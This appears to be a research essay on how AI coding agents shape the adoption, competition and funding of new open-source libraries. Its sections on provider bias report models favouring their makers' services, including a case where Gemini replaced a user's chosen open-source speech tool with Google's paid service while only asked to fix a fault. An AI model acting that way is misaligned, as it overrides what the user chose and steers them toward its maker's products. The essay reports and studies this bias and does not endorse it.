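### What Demirer and colleagues measured

Registry totals can't show whether AI makes individual developers produce more. Demirer and colleagues get closer by following more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They date each developer's adoption of an AI tool from Microsoft's records of Copilot use, or from traces in public code such as a CLAUDE.md file, which holds instructions for Claude Code. They match each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier and compare how the two change over the next 30 weeks. They use the earlier year because many apparent non-users in the same year may be using AI privately.

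Developers may adopt a new tool just when they are about to get busy, which would inflate the tool's apparent effect. To check this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging and running software. Developers who adopted Docker were making 23 percent more commits (saved sets of changes) by the end of the period, compared with 109 percent more for those who adopted coding agents that work alongside them. Timing can therefore explain only a small part of the increase among agent users.

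In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, a September 2026 article for MIT Sloan, Eastwood contrasts the 180 percent rise in coding with 50 percent more projects and 30 percent more releases. Neither smaller figure is a count of new open-source packages. The "projects" are repositories, old or new, that a developer worked in. A release is a numbered version published on GitHub, which can belong to a years-old project and need not appear on npm or PyPI.

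The figure for releases also leaves out the developers who matter most here, those who publish a first library with an agent's help. Demirer and colleagues measure each developer's change against that person's own earlier average, so they have to drop anyone who made no releases in the 11 weeks before adopting the tool. The effect also varies by tool. Releases rose 29 percent among people who adopted Claude Code, but barely at all among those who adopted OpenAI's Codex or Copilot's agent mode.

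Their data on app stores do cover new products. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000. There was no acceleration on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, perhaps because its developers use AI less.

Although more apps were released, total use of each month's new apps in their first three months stayed flat or fell. During 2025, the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 percent, and the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18 to 31 percent. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps are worse or whether people don't come across them.

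Coding agents don't choose people's phone apps, so newcomers can evidently end up with fewer users each when there are too many of them, even without AI making the selection. If new packages were getting a smaller share of downloads, that alone wouldn't show that agents were the cause.

### Newcomers that spread anyway

Some newer projects have still spread quickly. Bruno is an open-source alternative to Postman, a commercial tool for testing how programs exchange data. *The Customer Is the Builder* tracks installs through Homebrew, an installer popular on Macs. Bruno's installs rose from almost none to 75,820 a year, or 54 percent of Postman's total. That share is unusually high. AppFlowy, an open-source alternative to the note-taking product Notion, has reached 2.4 percent of Notion's installs. Bruno also predates ChatGPT, and the data don't show whether agents have helped it.

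The Craft suite is much newer. Between 30 September and 7 October 2026, its developers launched 12 applications intended to replace Photoshop, Word, Excel and other well-known products. At least 61 percent of the commits list an AI as co-author. By 12 October, the Photoshop replacement had 49,277 stars, and across the suite 2,075 outsiders had reported issues and 876 had proposed changes. This shows that software written largely by AI can attract a lot of human engagement, though the figures cover only the first twelve days. The developers rate the typical application as about half ready for real work.

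Both projects were described using a famous product's name. "An open-source Photoshop" needs no further explanation, and people who resent paying for the original are already looking for one. Such descriptions have become more common. Developers called 3.3 of every 100,000 new GitHub repositories an "open source alternative" in 2022, and 11.9 of every 100,000 over the latest twelve months. The developers of a new date library could try something similar by making it accept the same commands as the established one, so that users could switch without changing their programs, but people would still need to notice the new library.

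A company can also help a new package gain users, which an independent developer can't count on. Anthropic did this with its software kit, which is installed automatically with other packages.

People choose Bruno and the Craft applications by name, so neither shows what happens to a library that depends on agents choosing it. There seems to be no well-documented case of an unknown library that launched after coding agents arrived and spread mainly because agents picked it. Better Auth, the login package in Amplifying's follow-up, may come closest, but agents picked it only a few times in a test, which doesn't show that it is widely used.

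### Separating AI selection from a flood of projects

To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to compare packages that face the same rivals but differ in whether AI models saw them in training. A model's knowledge cutoff appears to make this possible. Suppose two equally good date libraries face the same rivals, but one came out a month before a popular model's cutoff and the other a month after. If agents choose packages based on what they learned in training, the earlier library should pull ahead once people start using that model, and its lead should be bigger in projects that agents write than in those people write by hand.

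vale.rocks' *AI is stifling tech adoption* calls the period between a model's cutoff and the present an "AI knowledge gap" and argues that it holds back new technology. No published study seems to have tested this by comparing the uptake of packages on either side of a cutoff.

The test is difficult because models' knowledge of software declines well before their official cutoff date. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) examined which library versions models specify when they write code. The typical version was 9 to 31 months older than the model's cutoff, depending on the model, and about 16 months older for GPT-5.4. *LibEvoBench* (2026) finds the same pattern in how well models use libraries. On tasks involving features that change between versions, scores fell by 4.8 points across releases that all came out before the cutoff, and by another 8.3 points after it. The paper attributes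 the decline to the smaller amount of code using newer versions that existed by the time of training.

A library released a month before the model's training cutoff would therefore have little more coverage in the training data than one released a month after. Comparing the two might show no difference even if agents strongly preferred packages that were well covered there. Researchers could compare libraries released two years apart instead, but the older one would also have had two more years to attract human users. To subtract that advantage, they would need the same comparison from before AI coding tools existed.

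It may be more practical to compare new projects before and after people change models, as when Claude Code moved from Prisma to Drizzle. The quality of the two packages and the number of rivals change little in the week a new model comes out. If agents' choices matter, new projects written with Claude Code should use Drizzle more often soon after the model changes, while handwritten projects should show no such shift. Researchers could use the same method to track a little-known package until the release of the first model with that package in its training data.

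Much of the data needed to compare AI-assisted projects with handwritten ones already exists. GitHub had 16.46 million public commits from September 2026 that credited an AI tool, and 87 percent of them named Claude Code. Crediting the AI is optional, so some projects counted as handwritten would contain AI code, which would make the difference between the two groups look smaller than it is. The comparison should also cover only new projects, because the packages in an existing project have usually been chosen already.

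A few existing studies come close to a test. Batikas's comparison of Python and R packages is one, but it covers only autocomplete. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) relates individual developers' AI use to the number of "new to the world" libraries they import. This is evidence about whether AI users are more or less willing to try new things, but not about what happens to a particular new package.

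Ibrahim and Zaki looked at whether success has shifted towards developers who were already successful. Some developers' packages consistently gain more dependents than others', because of the developers' skill, reputation or position. If AI favoured established names, this lasting advantage should matter more after ChatGPT. After adjusting for how careers change with age, they estimate that its weight shifted by 0.03, with a range from −0.22 to 0.23, so they found no change but can't exclude a fairly large one. Their record of contributions stops in September 2025, before most of the surge on npm. It also tracks developers rather than packages, so if a famous maintainer's new library succeeds, that counts as success for an established developer, not for a new project.

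## Competition and innovation among libraries

If fewer good new packages get started or noticed, users lose some variety, which is the loss Koren and colleagues' model measures.

Newcomers also push incumbents to improve. The maintainer of the old date library has more reason to fix its time-zone fault if users are leaving for a rival that handles time zones correctly. Sometimes a newcomer with a better design replaces the incumbent, which eventually helps even users who never compared the two. The January model includes neither effect, so its estimate of the loss to users leaves out any improvements that competition would have brought later.

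### How a worse library can stay ahead

The best-known economic account of how a worse technology keeps its lead comes from W. Brian Arthur. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled people who arrive one at a time and adopt one of two technologies, each of which improves as more people adopt it. Puffert, in *path dependence*, reproduces an example in which everybody gets the same benefit from a given technology:

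| Previous adoptions of that technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of adopting A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Benefit of adopting B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first person gets 10 units of benefit from A and only 4 from B, so they adopt A. That makes A slightly better and leaves B at 4, so everyone after them adopts A too. The first 100 people get 1,495 units in total, but they would have got 1,885 if they had all adopted B. Each person made the best choice available at the time, and nobody had a reason to adopt B early.

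In another version of Arthur's model, half the people prefer A and half prefer B, and neither technology is better overall. Once one of them is more than 20 adoptions ahead, even people who would otherwise prefer its rival choose it, so the rival never gets another user. Chance decides which one gets that lead, which takes about 440 adoptions on average with Arthur's numbers. An AI model could create such a lead much faster, because it chooses for many developers at once. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), the working-paper version, also shows that a small improvement to the losing technology after that point changes nothing. A new date library that is only slightly better would be in the same position.

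Libraries get better with use, as people report faults, write tutorials and publish code that AI models later learn from. But Arthur notes that two technologies can share the market if the gains from adoption eventually level off. AI models' skill with a library may level off in this way, since the results of Gu and colleagues hint that extra public code helps little once there is enough of it.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that people can see a bad outcome coming and avoid it. According to Puffert, they argued that the supplier of technology B could sell it below cost at first and make the money back later. This is harder for a volunteer with a date library, since the price is already zero and there may be no later profit. A company that backs a library can at least pay to promote it.

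Liebowitz and Margolis also questioned the most famous example of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard. They cited studies in which the rival Dvorak layout was at most 2 to 6 percent more efficient, which would hardly justify retraining every typist. A library's long dominance likewise doesn't show that a much better one lost out.

Lock-in also depends on how hard it is to switch later, and coding agents are making switching easier. Bleasel describes how Theo Browne's agents converted the compiler for TypeScript, a version of JavaScript, from the language Go to Rust in October 2026. The new compiler passes nearly all of the original's tests. Replacing a date library in a working program is a much smaller job. Agents may therefore favour established libraries in new projects while also making those libraries easier to replace.

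### When agents copy past choices

In Arthur's model, a technology stays ahead because it improves with use. An agent that copies past choices could keep an incumbent library ahead of a newer one even if neither ever changed.

Suppose a new date library is the better choice for 70 percent of projects and the old one is better for the other 30 percent. Some choices are independent, meaning that a person compares the two libraries and picks the better one for the project. Agents make the rest by copying code written in the previous round. A round could be the time between one AI model and the next. The new library starts with no users. At a temperature of 1, agents pick each library in proportion to its share of the previous round's code. At 0.6, they pick the more common library more often than its share, and at zero they always pick it. The table shows the new library's eventual share of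 new projects.

| Independent choices | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% | 4% | 4% |
| 10% | 70% | 9% | 7% |
| 20% | 70% | 25% | 14% |
| 25% | 70% | 91% | 18% |
| 50% | 70% | 81% | 35% |
| 75% | 70% | 74% | 78% |

Agents that choose libraries in proportion to their existing shares only delay the newcomer. If 10 percent of choices are independent, it needs seven rounds to get halfway to the share it deserves. If agents exaggerate the leader's share, the newcomer overtakes the incumbent only when more than about 21 percent of choices are independent. Otherwise, it never gets past about 30 percent of new projects. If 25 percent are independent, it takes 12 rounds to reach half of all new projects, or six years if a round lasts six months. It eventually reaches 91 percent, including many projects that the old library would have suited better. If agents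 always pick the leader, more than 71 percent of choices must be independent for the newcomer to overtake the incumbent.

Agents can also make some of the independent choices. If people make 10 percent of choices independently, the newcomer can still overtake at a temperature of 0.6 as long as agents compare the libraries on merit in about 12 percent of their own choices. Claude Code's move from Prisma to Drizzle suggests that agents already do more than copy. But a person who asks a chatbot which library to use may not be making an independent choice.

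### The case for fewer libraries

Singla and Davis (2026) point out in *Software Supply Chains are Dead* that a project that uses a package also takes on the package's dependencies, its security flaws and its maintainer's decisions about what to change. They also cite Sonatype's count of more than 1.23 million known malicious packages across the major registries. An agent that sticks to a few established packages is less likely to install a malicious one.

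Users also tend to have found more of the bugs in widely used packages. If most programs use the same date library, they can exchange dates without conversion, and a developer who joins a new team already knows the library. Twist and Zhang warn that the wide range of packages agents import for TypeScript may lead to inconsistent choices within a project.

The January model gives a rough estimate of when these benefits outweigh the loss of variety. If the number of packages halved, the remaining ones would have to be 59 percent better on average to leave users as well off, using the paper's value for how easily users swap packages (σ = 1.5). If packages were much closer substitutes (σ = 4), 19 percent would be enough. Concentration is therefore easier to justify for checking passwords, where nearly everyone needs the same thing done correctly, than for drawing charts, where needs differ more.

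That calculation covers only the packages that exist today, not the improvements that rivals might bring. It also assumes that the surviving packages are better, which needn't be true if agents choose them by default. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* notes that an agent that consistently favours certain libraries spreads their risks as well as their benefits across many programs. Two or three well-maintained password libraries might be safer than one, because people could switch if theirs had a serious flaw.

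### When the AI's maker also sells the tools

If AI models tend to choose popular packages, a new package can at least get chosen by becoming popular. That may not be enough if a model favours products that its maker sells.

*The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) was an early study of which companies' services AI models choose. It gave seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 17,014 programming prompts covering 30 kinds of task, such as sending email or recognising speech. For prompts that asked for new code, it used the Gini index to measure how unevenly the models used different providers. The index is 0 when all providers get equal use and approaches 1 when one gets nearly all of it. The median was 0.80. In speech recognition, more than 78 percent of the programs used Google's services.

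The models' choices didn't simply follow market share. Amazon had 32 percent of the cloud market and Microsoft's Azure had 23 percent, but over 30 percent of the cloud-hosting programs used Amazon and only 2 percent used Azure. The models may still have learned this preference from their training data, since the mix of providers in public example code may differ from their shares of sales.

The models also sometimes replaced a service the user had already chosen, doing so in 2 percent of 571,057 responses to requests such as fixing or translating existing code. The study began when one of its authors asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to fix a program that used Dragonfly, an open-source speech tool. Gemini replaced Dragonfly with Google's paid service, while GPT-3.5 just fixed the fault.

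That incident looks like a model promoting its maker's product, but the product's general popularity could also explain it, since models from other makers favoured Google and Amazon too. To separate the two explanations, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, built a test called VIBENCH. It has 20 scenarios in which several companies offer a comparable service, such as file storage or translation. They compared ten models linked to Google, OpenAI, Amazon, IBM or Alibaba with three models from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, which have no services in the test. If Google's models choose Google more often than those three do, Google's general popularity can't easily explain the difference.

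When writing single pieces of code, six of the ten models favoured their maker's services by a statistically significant margin. The largest gap was 18.8 percentage points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, followed by 12.2 for Amazon's Nova Pro and 7.9 for GPT-5.4 Mini. (Microsoft's Azure counts as OpenAI's in this test because Microsoft and OpenAI are partners.) The gaps grew when seven of the models worked as agents and wrote ten-file projects, reaching 39.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30.8 for Nova Pro. Showing the models a list of alternatives reduced the gap for some and increased it for others.

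Catal and colleagues also found that early choices tended to persist. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file, Google also appeared in 90.3 percent of later files that did unrelated jobs. Some of this could reflect a general tendency to choose Google, which the model did in about three-quarters of first files. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus seldom started with an Alibaba service, but when it did, Alibaba appeared in 77.8 percent of the later files. This is better evidence of persistence, although it comes from only about nine projects. Using one company for everything can also be sensible, since the developer then has one account and one bill.

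These studies mostly concern commercial services, and VIBENCH included no Anthropic models. But AI companies have also started buying open-source projects. Anthropic bought Bun, which runs JavaScript programs outside the browser, in December 2025, and OpenAI has announced a deal for Astral, which makes the Python tools uv and Ruff. In Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026), Claude Code chose Bun in 63 percent of answers about JavaScript tools, compared with 13 percent for OpenAI's Codex. For feature flags, which switch parts of a program on and off, Codex chose Statsig, a product OpenAI had bought, in 27 percent of answers, while Claude Code never made it the first choice.

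Amplifying stresses that these are only correlations, and the Bun figures come from 30 answers per agent. The tested Claude model's training data ended about four months before the purchase, so that data can't have included news of the deal. Anthropic could have bought a tool its model already favoured, or influenced the model's choice in later training. Running the same prompts on models from before and after a purchase would help to distinguish between these explanations.

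Bun is a newer competitor to the incumbent, Node.js, so an AI company's backing can help a new project, but only one that the company owns or wants to promote. If each company's agent favours a different set of tools, several libraries could survive for the same job, and developers would choose among them mainly by choosing an agent. An independent library would then have to compete with tools that each agent's maker has a financial reason to favour.

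### Code written instead of imported

Agents can increasingly do without a package, but the January model doesn't include this possibility. In Amplifying's comparison of Claude Code and Codex, the two agents had the same top choice in seven of 12 categories, and in six of those seven, it was to write the code themselves.

To find out how far this could go, Singla and Davis had an agent remove packages from existing JavaScript and TypeScript projects. They chose nine packages, ranging from the identifier generator nanoid to the web framework Express, and 20 projects that used each one. The agent found what each project used the package for, wrote replacement code and reran the project's checks. In 166 of the 180 cases, every check that had passed before still passed. All 20 replacements for nanoid worked, as did 16 of the 20 for lodash, a large collection of general-purpose functions. On average,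 the new code offered 93 percent fewer functions to the rest of the program than the original package, because each project had needed only a small part of it.

These projects were good candidates because only those with a working set of tests were included. Tests also miss faults that nobody thought to check for. The nine packages are very well known, so the model had probably seen their code in training, and an unfamiliar newcomer might be harder to replace. In *Agentic Dependency Transformations*, Kitada, Higo and Kula (2026) study replacements in the Python framework Flask and call for independent checks on the new code and limits on where it may come from.

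Small packages are the most vulnerable to AI. Nolan Lawson, who wrote blob-util, a JavaScript library for handling files, says in *The fate of “small” open source* (2025) that the era of such small, low-value libraries is over. Browsers had already taken over much of what they did, and AI took over the rest. Lawson still sees plenty left to write, including projects with new ideas. A reader, Ralph Haygood, objected that avoiding a small library can mean giving up code that millions of websites have used for about ten years.

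In *The robots are replacing the packages*, the package maker Spatie describes the same change. A developer who needed file uploads used to look through the available packages and install a popular one, whereas an agent starts building the feature itself.

This weakens the link between fewer packages and less variety. Code written for one project can fit its needs more closely than any package, so users may lose less than they do in the January model. But maintaining that code takes more work. When a library's maintainer fixes a time-zone fault, everybody who updates gets the fix. If 1,000 projects have their own versions, the developers of each one have to find and fix the fault separately. Ideas also spread less easily, because a clever solution in one company's private code doesn't help anyone else.

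It also removes a common starting point for new maintainers, since one person can finish and publish a small useful package. Incumbents face the same threat, but some have features that are much harder to rebuild. In the follow-up study by Amplifying, Stripe's share of choices for payments rose from 91 percent in February to 100 percent with Fable 5, and GitHub Actions rose from 94 to 100 percent. But another leader, the component set shadcn/ui, fell from 90 to 52 percent.

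### Rebuilding a whole project

Agents can also recreate much larger projects, which helps challengers with money but little time. The best-known case is vinext, Cloudflare's rebuild of Next.js, which took a week and, according to LeadDev, cost $1,100 in AI usage. Vercel, the company behind Next.js, makes money by hosting programs built with it, and Cloudflare wanted those programs to run easily on its own servers. Cloudflare could have started from the original code, which was already free to copy, but the rebuild gave it a version designed around its own systems.

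Vinext's first release was far from a full replacement for Next.js. Cloudflare's *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* labels it experimental, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* judged it not ready for real use. Bleasel reports that Vercel found seven security flaws in the first week and the security company Hacktron found 24, including one that leaked users' login sessions. Vinext has since reached version 1.0, and Cloudflare recommends it as the default way to run Next.js programs on its platform. It still depends on the original, because its agents check daily for the Next.js team's changes.

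The rebuild relied partly on tests taken from Next.js. Willison (2026), in *tldraw issue*, argues that a thorough set of tests is now enough to recreate an open-source library from scratch, even in another language. Good tests make strangers more willing to trust a new package, but they also make it easier to copy. In February 2026, the team behind the whiteboard tool tldraw proposed moving its tests to a private repository. Steve Ruiz later said that this was mostly a joke, and the tests stayed public.

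Licences may offer little protection against this kind of copying. In March 2026, the maintainer of chardet, a Python library that detects text encoding, rewrote it with Claude. The maintainer then replaced its licence, which required people who distributed modified versions to share their changes, with one that doesn't. Mark Pilgrim, who wrote the original, objected that the rewrite wasn't independent of the old code. Two open-source lawyers have sided with the maintainer or leaned that way, but no court has ruled on the dispute.

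Some companies have closed their code, although copying isn't always the stated reason. The scheduling company Cal.com did so in April, saying that AI tools for finding security flaws had made open code too dangerous. It left a smaller version open, without features such as team accounts. The forum software company Discourse disagreed about the danger and kept its code open.

Bleasel argues that people valued open-source projects less for the code, which anyone could already copy, than for the ability to inspect and repair them, the community, the hosted version, and the people who understood the problem. Anthropic bought the company behind Bun even though it had no revenue and Anthropic could have copied the code for free.

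This is more reassuring for established projects than for new ones. A new date library, for example, has no community and no record of fixing faults quickly. If it handles time zones better than the incumbent, the incumbent's maintainer can ask an agent to add the same improvement that day. Competition then benefits the old library's users right away, but the new library may lose the only reason anybody had to switch. Its author still has the knowledge behind the improvement, and companies sometimes pay for such knowledge, as in the Bun deal, but few small libraries attract a buyer.

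Closing the source would make copying harder but could leave the newcomer with fewer users. The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto writes that agents choose free and open software more readily than closed commercial products. Stripe is an exception, but a few dozen lines of code can't easily replace payment processing the way they can often replace date handling.

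## Whether the proposed remedies would help newcomers

The remedies Koren and colleagues propose would all pay maintainers more. One of their theorems gives the lowest payment that would keep developers starting as many projects as before AI.

### How much an AI-mediated user must be worth

AI makes building cheaper in the model, so developers can accept a somewhat lower reward per user and still start the same number of projects. As a fraction of the old reward, the lowest they can accept is:

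(1 − v)^ω, where ω = (1/θ) ÷ (1/β + 1/σ − 1/γ)

With the paper's values, ω is 0.1. If 70 percent of users go through an AI, the fraction is 0.3^0.1, or about 0.89, so the reward can fall by only about 11 percent. The permitted fall is small because entry responds about 3.3 times as strongly to the reward as to the usefulness of existing packages.

Both 84 percent figures mentioned earlier follow from this limit. An AI-mediated user must be worth at least 84 percent as much as a direct one or, if AI-mediated users bring nothing, at least 84 percent of the reward must be independent of how people use the package. A combination can also work. If half the reward is independent in this way, AI-mediated users must bring 68 percent of what direct users contribute to the other half.

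The 84 percent figure depends on how much AI helps. If AI made packages 180 percent more useful, in line with the largest coding gains Demirer and colleagues found, the reward could fall by 27 percent. An AI-mediated user would then need to be worth only 62 percent of a direct one.

Koren and colleagues also write that open source can last only if AI-mediated users bring in some revenue, even if it is less than direct users bring. Meeting that looser condition stops the reward from disappearing as everybody moves to AI, but it doesn't keep entry at its old level. Staying within the σ/θ threshold in their conclusion doesn't either, because that threshold concerns average quality. In the worked example, a vibe discount of one half doesn't lower average quality but still leaves 32 percent fewer new projects.

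In the model, even income that doesn't depend on AI is earned per user, so a package without users gets none. The theorem gives the total payment needed across all packages, and a real scheme could reach that total while paying almost all of it to incumbents.

### Sharing revenue according to use

The paper's best-known proposal is a "Spotify for open source", in which AI companies share subscription revenue with maintainers based on how much their agents use each package. Koren and colleagues argue that agents already identify the packages they import, so collecting audited usage counts would be cheap and would barely affect users' privacy.

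Hackaday objects that the money would go to whichever packages were most common in the training data. It compares this with Spotify itself, where it says about 80 percent of artists are rarely played and earn almost nothing.

Unequal payments wouldn't by themselves discourage new projects. Founders in the model don't know how good their project will be, so a fund that pays mostly hit projects still gives them a reason to start, as long as a new package has a fair chance of becoming a hit. Hackaday is too confident that agents will use only the most common packages, since Claude Code switched from Prisma to Drizzle. But even a temporary preference for incumbents could keep money from a newcomer in its first years, when its maintainer is deciding whether to continue.

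Suppose a fund sets aside $10,000 a year for date libraries and divides it among them in proportion to how many programs use each one. There are 80,000 older programs, all using the incumbent, and agents write another 20,000 this year. On merit, the new library should get half of this year's programs. The table shows the new library's yearly payout.

| Programs the fund counts | Agents pick the newcomer 5% of the time | Agents pick it 50% of the time |
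|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | $100 | $1,000 |
| Only this year's 20,000 | $500 | $5,000 |

The fund could multiply the newcomer's income by five by ignoring older programs, even if agents kept choosing the same packages. But the incumbent's maintainer would then earn nothing for keeping 80,000 older programs working, which is a large part of the job.

Payments per download would be tiny for a new package. *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II*, published by OpenSSF, an industry group for open-source security, puts downloads from package registries at about 10 trillion a year. Even a fund of $1 billion a year would pay only $100 per million downloads, so a package with 100 downloads a week would earn 52 cents a year. Maintainers could also inflate their counts, such as by splitting one library into ten packages so that each use counts ten times.

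Getting companies to agree may be harder than counting. Whitacre once proposed a similar charge, a line for open source on the invoices of large cloud providers, and learned from talking with candidate companies that "coordination and will" are hard to secure.

In *Nobody pays for open source. We can force them to*, Seldo (2026) proposes collecting the money from companies through registries instead. Seldo, who worked at npm for five years, points out that companies already pay firms such as JFrog, Docker and Sonatype for registry-level services, and wants a share of those payments to go to maintainers automatically. This wouldn't require AI companies to cooperate, but newcomers would still get very little if the money were divided according to downloads.

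### Grants and free subscriptions

A grant can go to a package that nobody has installed yet, but funders have to choose the recipients. Developers were publishing about 100,000 npm packages a month by May 2026, and giving each package $1,000 would cost $100 million a month. Most funders shortlist packages by looking at what people already use.

Sentry, which sells error-tracking software, raised its annual giving to open source from $750,000 to $1 million in 2026 (Miricioiu, *We just gave a million dollars to Open Source maintainers*, 2026). According to Linuxiac's *Sentry Pledges $1 Million to Open Source Maintainers* (2026), $495,000 went through thanks.dev, a service that finds a company's dependencies and pays their maintainers. Another $305,000 went to foundations and other organisations, and $100,000 to a fund for critical packages. The team behind Syntax, Sentry's podcast, distributed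 the last $100,000 to individual developers and projects. An unknown project would have its best chance of funding from the Syntax team's share, although the recipients Linuxiac names include famous video tools such as FFmpeg and OBS.

Sentry also started the Open Source Pledge, whose member companies choose whom to pay and send the money directly. In RedMonk's *Vlad Miricioiu on the Software Stewardship Lab* (2026), Miricioiu says that companies often didn't know which packages they depended on. Streed's *Prefect's open source sponsorship* (2026) reports that Prefect, which makes software for running data pipelines, supported the libraries that its products depend on. A new library can qualify for such funding if a sponsor has already adopted it, but it is a poor fit for HeroDevs' fund, which according to Slashdot supports critical components that are often near the end of their life.

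A person choosing which projects to fund can be more flexible. *OSS Grants* (rauchg, 2025) lists awards from Guillermo Rauch, who runs Vercel. They funded experiments and small packages for sound and animation, as well as the upkeep of foundational libraries.

Anthropic and OpenAI give maintainers free access to their AI products instead of a share of revenue. The table shows the main terms.

| Scheme | What it provides | How a new package could qualify |
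|---|---|---|
| Sentry's giving | $1 million in 2026 | Sentry or its partners use it or pick it |
| Open Source Pledge | $2,000 a year per developer employed; $7.2 million raised by October 2026 | A member company chooses it |
| Prefect's sponsorship | $40,000 among 12 recipients in 2026 | Prefect's products rely on it |
| HeroDevs' fund | $20 million | It becomes a critical component |
| OSS Grants | 35 grants of $1,000 | Rauch picks it |
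| Claude for Open Source | Six months of Claude Ultra | It reaches a threshold, its author has contributed widely elsewhere, or Anthropic makes an exception |
| Codex for Open Source | Six months of ChatGPT Pro, plus credits from a $1 million fund | OpenAI accepts that it is important |

Anthropic has lowered its thresholds for giving open-source maintainers free Claude Max. In February 2026, a maintainer needed a project with 5,000 stars or 1 million monthly npm downloads (Willison, 2026, *Free Claude Max for (large project) open source maintainers*). Anthropic now accepts 200,000 monthly downloads across all registries, 500 dependent repositories or 100 dependent packages. The date library from last spring would still miss these thresholds, but its author could qualify with 100 pull requests merged into other people's projects over the past year.

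OpenAI's *Codex for Open Source* invites maintainers of "widely used" projects to apply. Willison's *Codex for Open Source* (2026) reports that the application form includes questions about stars, downloads or the project's importance. The terms leave the decision to OpenAI's "sole discretion". Both companies encourage applications from people who don't meet the usual criteria, but they still ask for projects that already matter to others. In November, *Now Available* (2026), from the cloud software foundation CNCF, also announced free Claude Ultra for maintainers of the foundation's projects. A new project would first need the foundation to accept it.

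A free subscription doesn't make each user more valuable to a maintainer. The February plan normally cost $200 a month, so six months of it was worth $1,200 however many people used the package. A subscription can lower a maintainer's costs, but in the model, lower building costs don't lead to more released packages, while lower release and maintenance costs do. Subscriptions would therefore help more if maintainers used them for bug reports and documentation than for writing the first version. A grant for release and maintenance could help too, but the funder would have to offer it to projects before they had users.

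Such support can also end. In October 2026, the hosting company DigitalOcean told some maintainers that they would get no more free credits (Prakash, 2026, *DigitalOcean Quietly Ends Open Source Credits Program*).

Governments and endowments could be more patient than companies. Whitacre cites Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund as the best example of funding through taxation, and is also involved in the Open Source Endowment. The Open Source Initiative's *ATO 2026* (2026) describes a conference session led by the endowment's director. To replace missing newcomers, such funds will need to reserve money for projects without many users, because money for critical infrastructure will mostly go to packages that have already succeeded.

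### What a newcomer can charge for

Seldo argues that even well-known projects have failed to make companies pay through their licences. In 2021 Elastic restricted the licence of its search software, Elasticsearch, to stop Amazon from selling it as a service. Amazon continued the service with its own copy of the code, and Elastic returned to an open-source licence in 2024. The database company Redis changed its licence in March 2024. The big cloud providers quickly backed a rival copy, and Redis returned to an open-source licence in May 2025.

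A new date library is even less able to charge. Nobody would need to copy it, because the incumbent is free and an agent can write the few functions a project needs.

Some projects keep their code free but ask businesses to pay a maintenance fee before they open issues, join discussions or download official releases. Such a fee could do a new project more harm than good, because it needs people to report its bugs, while an established project can do without some of those conversations.

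Support, custom features or a hosted version would be easier to sell, but buyers need to trust the seller. Commercial open-source companies ranked brand and trust above code as their main competitive advantage in Linux Foundation research from November 2026. A new project has had little time to build a brand or earn trust. Few maintainers earn much anyway, since 60 percent were unpaid in a 2024 survey cited by Slashdot, and only 26 percent of the rest earned more than $1,000 a year.

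### Documentation written for agents

Paying maintainers according to use does not help a package that agents never install. Maintainers can try to make their packages easier for agents to use by writing documentation for agents. They can publish an llms.txt file, which is a plain-text guide for AI systems to a website's documentation, or a skill, which is a set of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. They can also provide a documentation server, which lets an agent look up current documentation while it works.

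A newcomer can offer all of these from the first day and has little to lose by doing so. The decision is harder for a project that relies on visits to its website. Adam Wathan disclosed Tailwind's fall in revenue in a comment on a proposal to add an llms.txt file to Tailwind's site.

Older models often struggled with unfamiliar libraries even when they had the right documentation. In *To See is Not to Master*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 356 tasks for two recently released Python libraries and gave models an exact description of every function each task required. DeepSeek-V3 solved 39 percent of the tasks for one library on the first attempt, compared with 30 percent without the descriptions. Some models skipped a necessary conversion or left out arguments. Training models on practice examples made from the documentation raised success rates by 14 to 32 percentage points, but a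 volunteer maintainer can't retrain other people's models.

*Learning from Execution* (2026) also finds many failures even when models have all the documentation they need. It proposes running the generated code and turning the results into guidelines for using the library. A maintainer could similarly publish the mistakes agents make, with corrected examples.

More recent agents do better but still don't make full use of new libraries. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write libraries for 15 kinds of job. Three other agents had to use these libraries in 242 programming problems, with instructions to read the documentation and write as little extra code as possible. On average, their programs passed 84 to 87 percent of the tests, whichever agent had written the library.

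The agents also passed 86 percent without any library, since every problem was solvable without one, so the pass rates don't establish that they used the libraries correctly. Agents did adopt the libraries, but often rewrote features that the libraries already had. Orlanski and colleagues examined a sample of this extra code and attributed 64 percent of cases to rigid or awkward design and 14 percent to missing features.

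One agent got better results by first sketching programs that would use its library, including those programs as working examples, and having other agents test the design. Programs written with the resulting libraries were 6.8 percent simpler. These libraries also shared fewer function names with established ones, so a new library may not have to imitate an established one to be easy for agents to use.

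Using even mature, human-written libraries cost 14 cents more per problem than using no library, and barely raised the share of tests passed. The libraries did make the code shorter and simpler. But an agent trained only to pass tests at low cost would have little reason to install a library, even a well-documented one.

In all of these tests, the agents had been told which library to use or given its documentation, so the tests don't show whether an agent would have found the library by itself. Twist and Zhang find that agents working on real projects import the packages that are conventional in each language, such as React and Next.js in TypeScript. Good documentation can help a new package keep its users, but an agent that doesn't know the package exists won't look for its llms.txt file.

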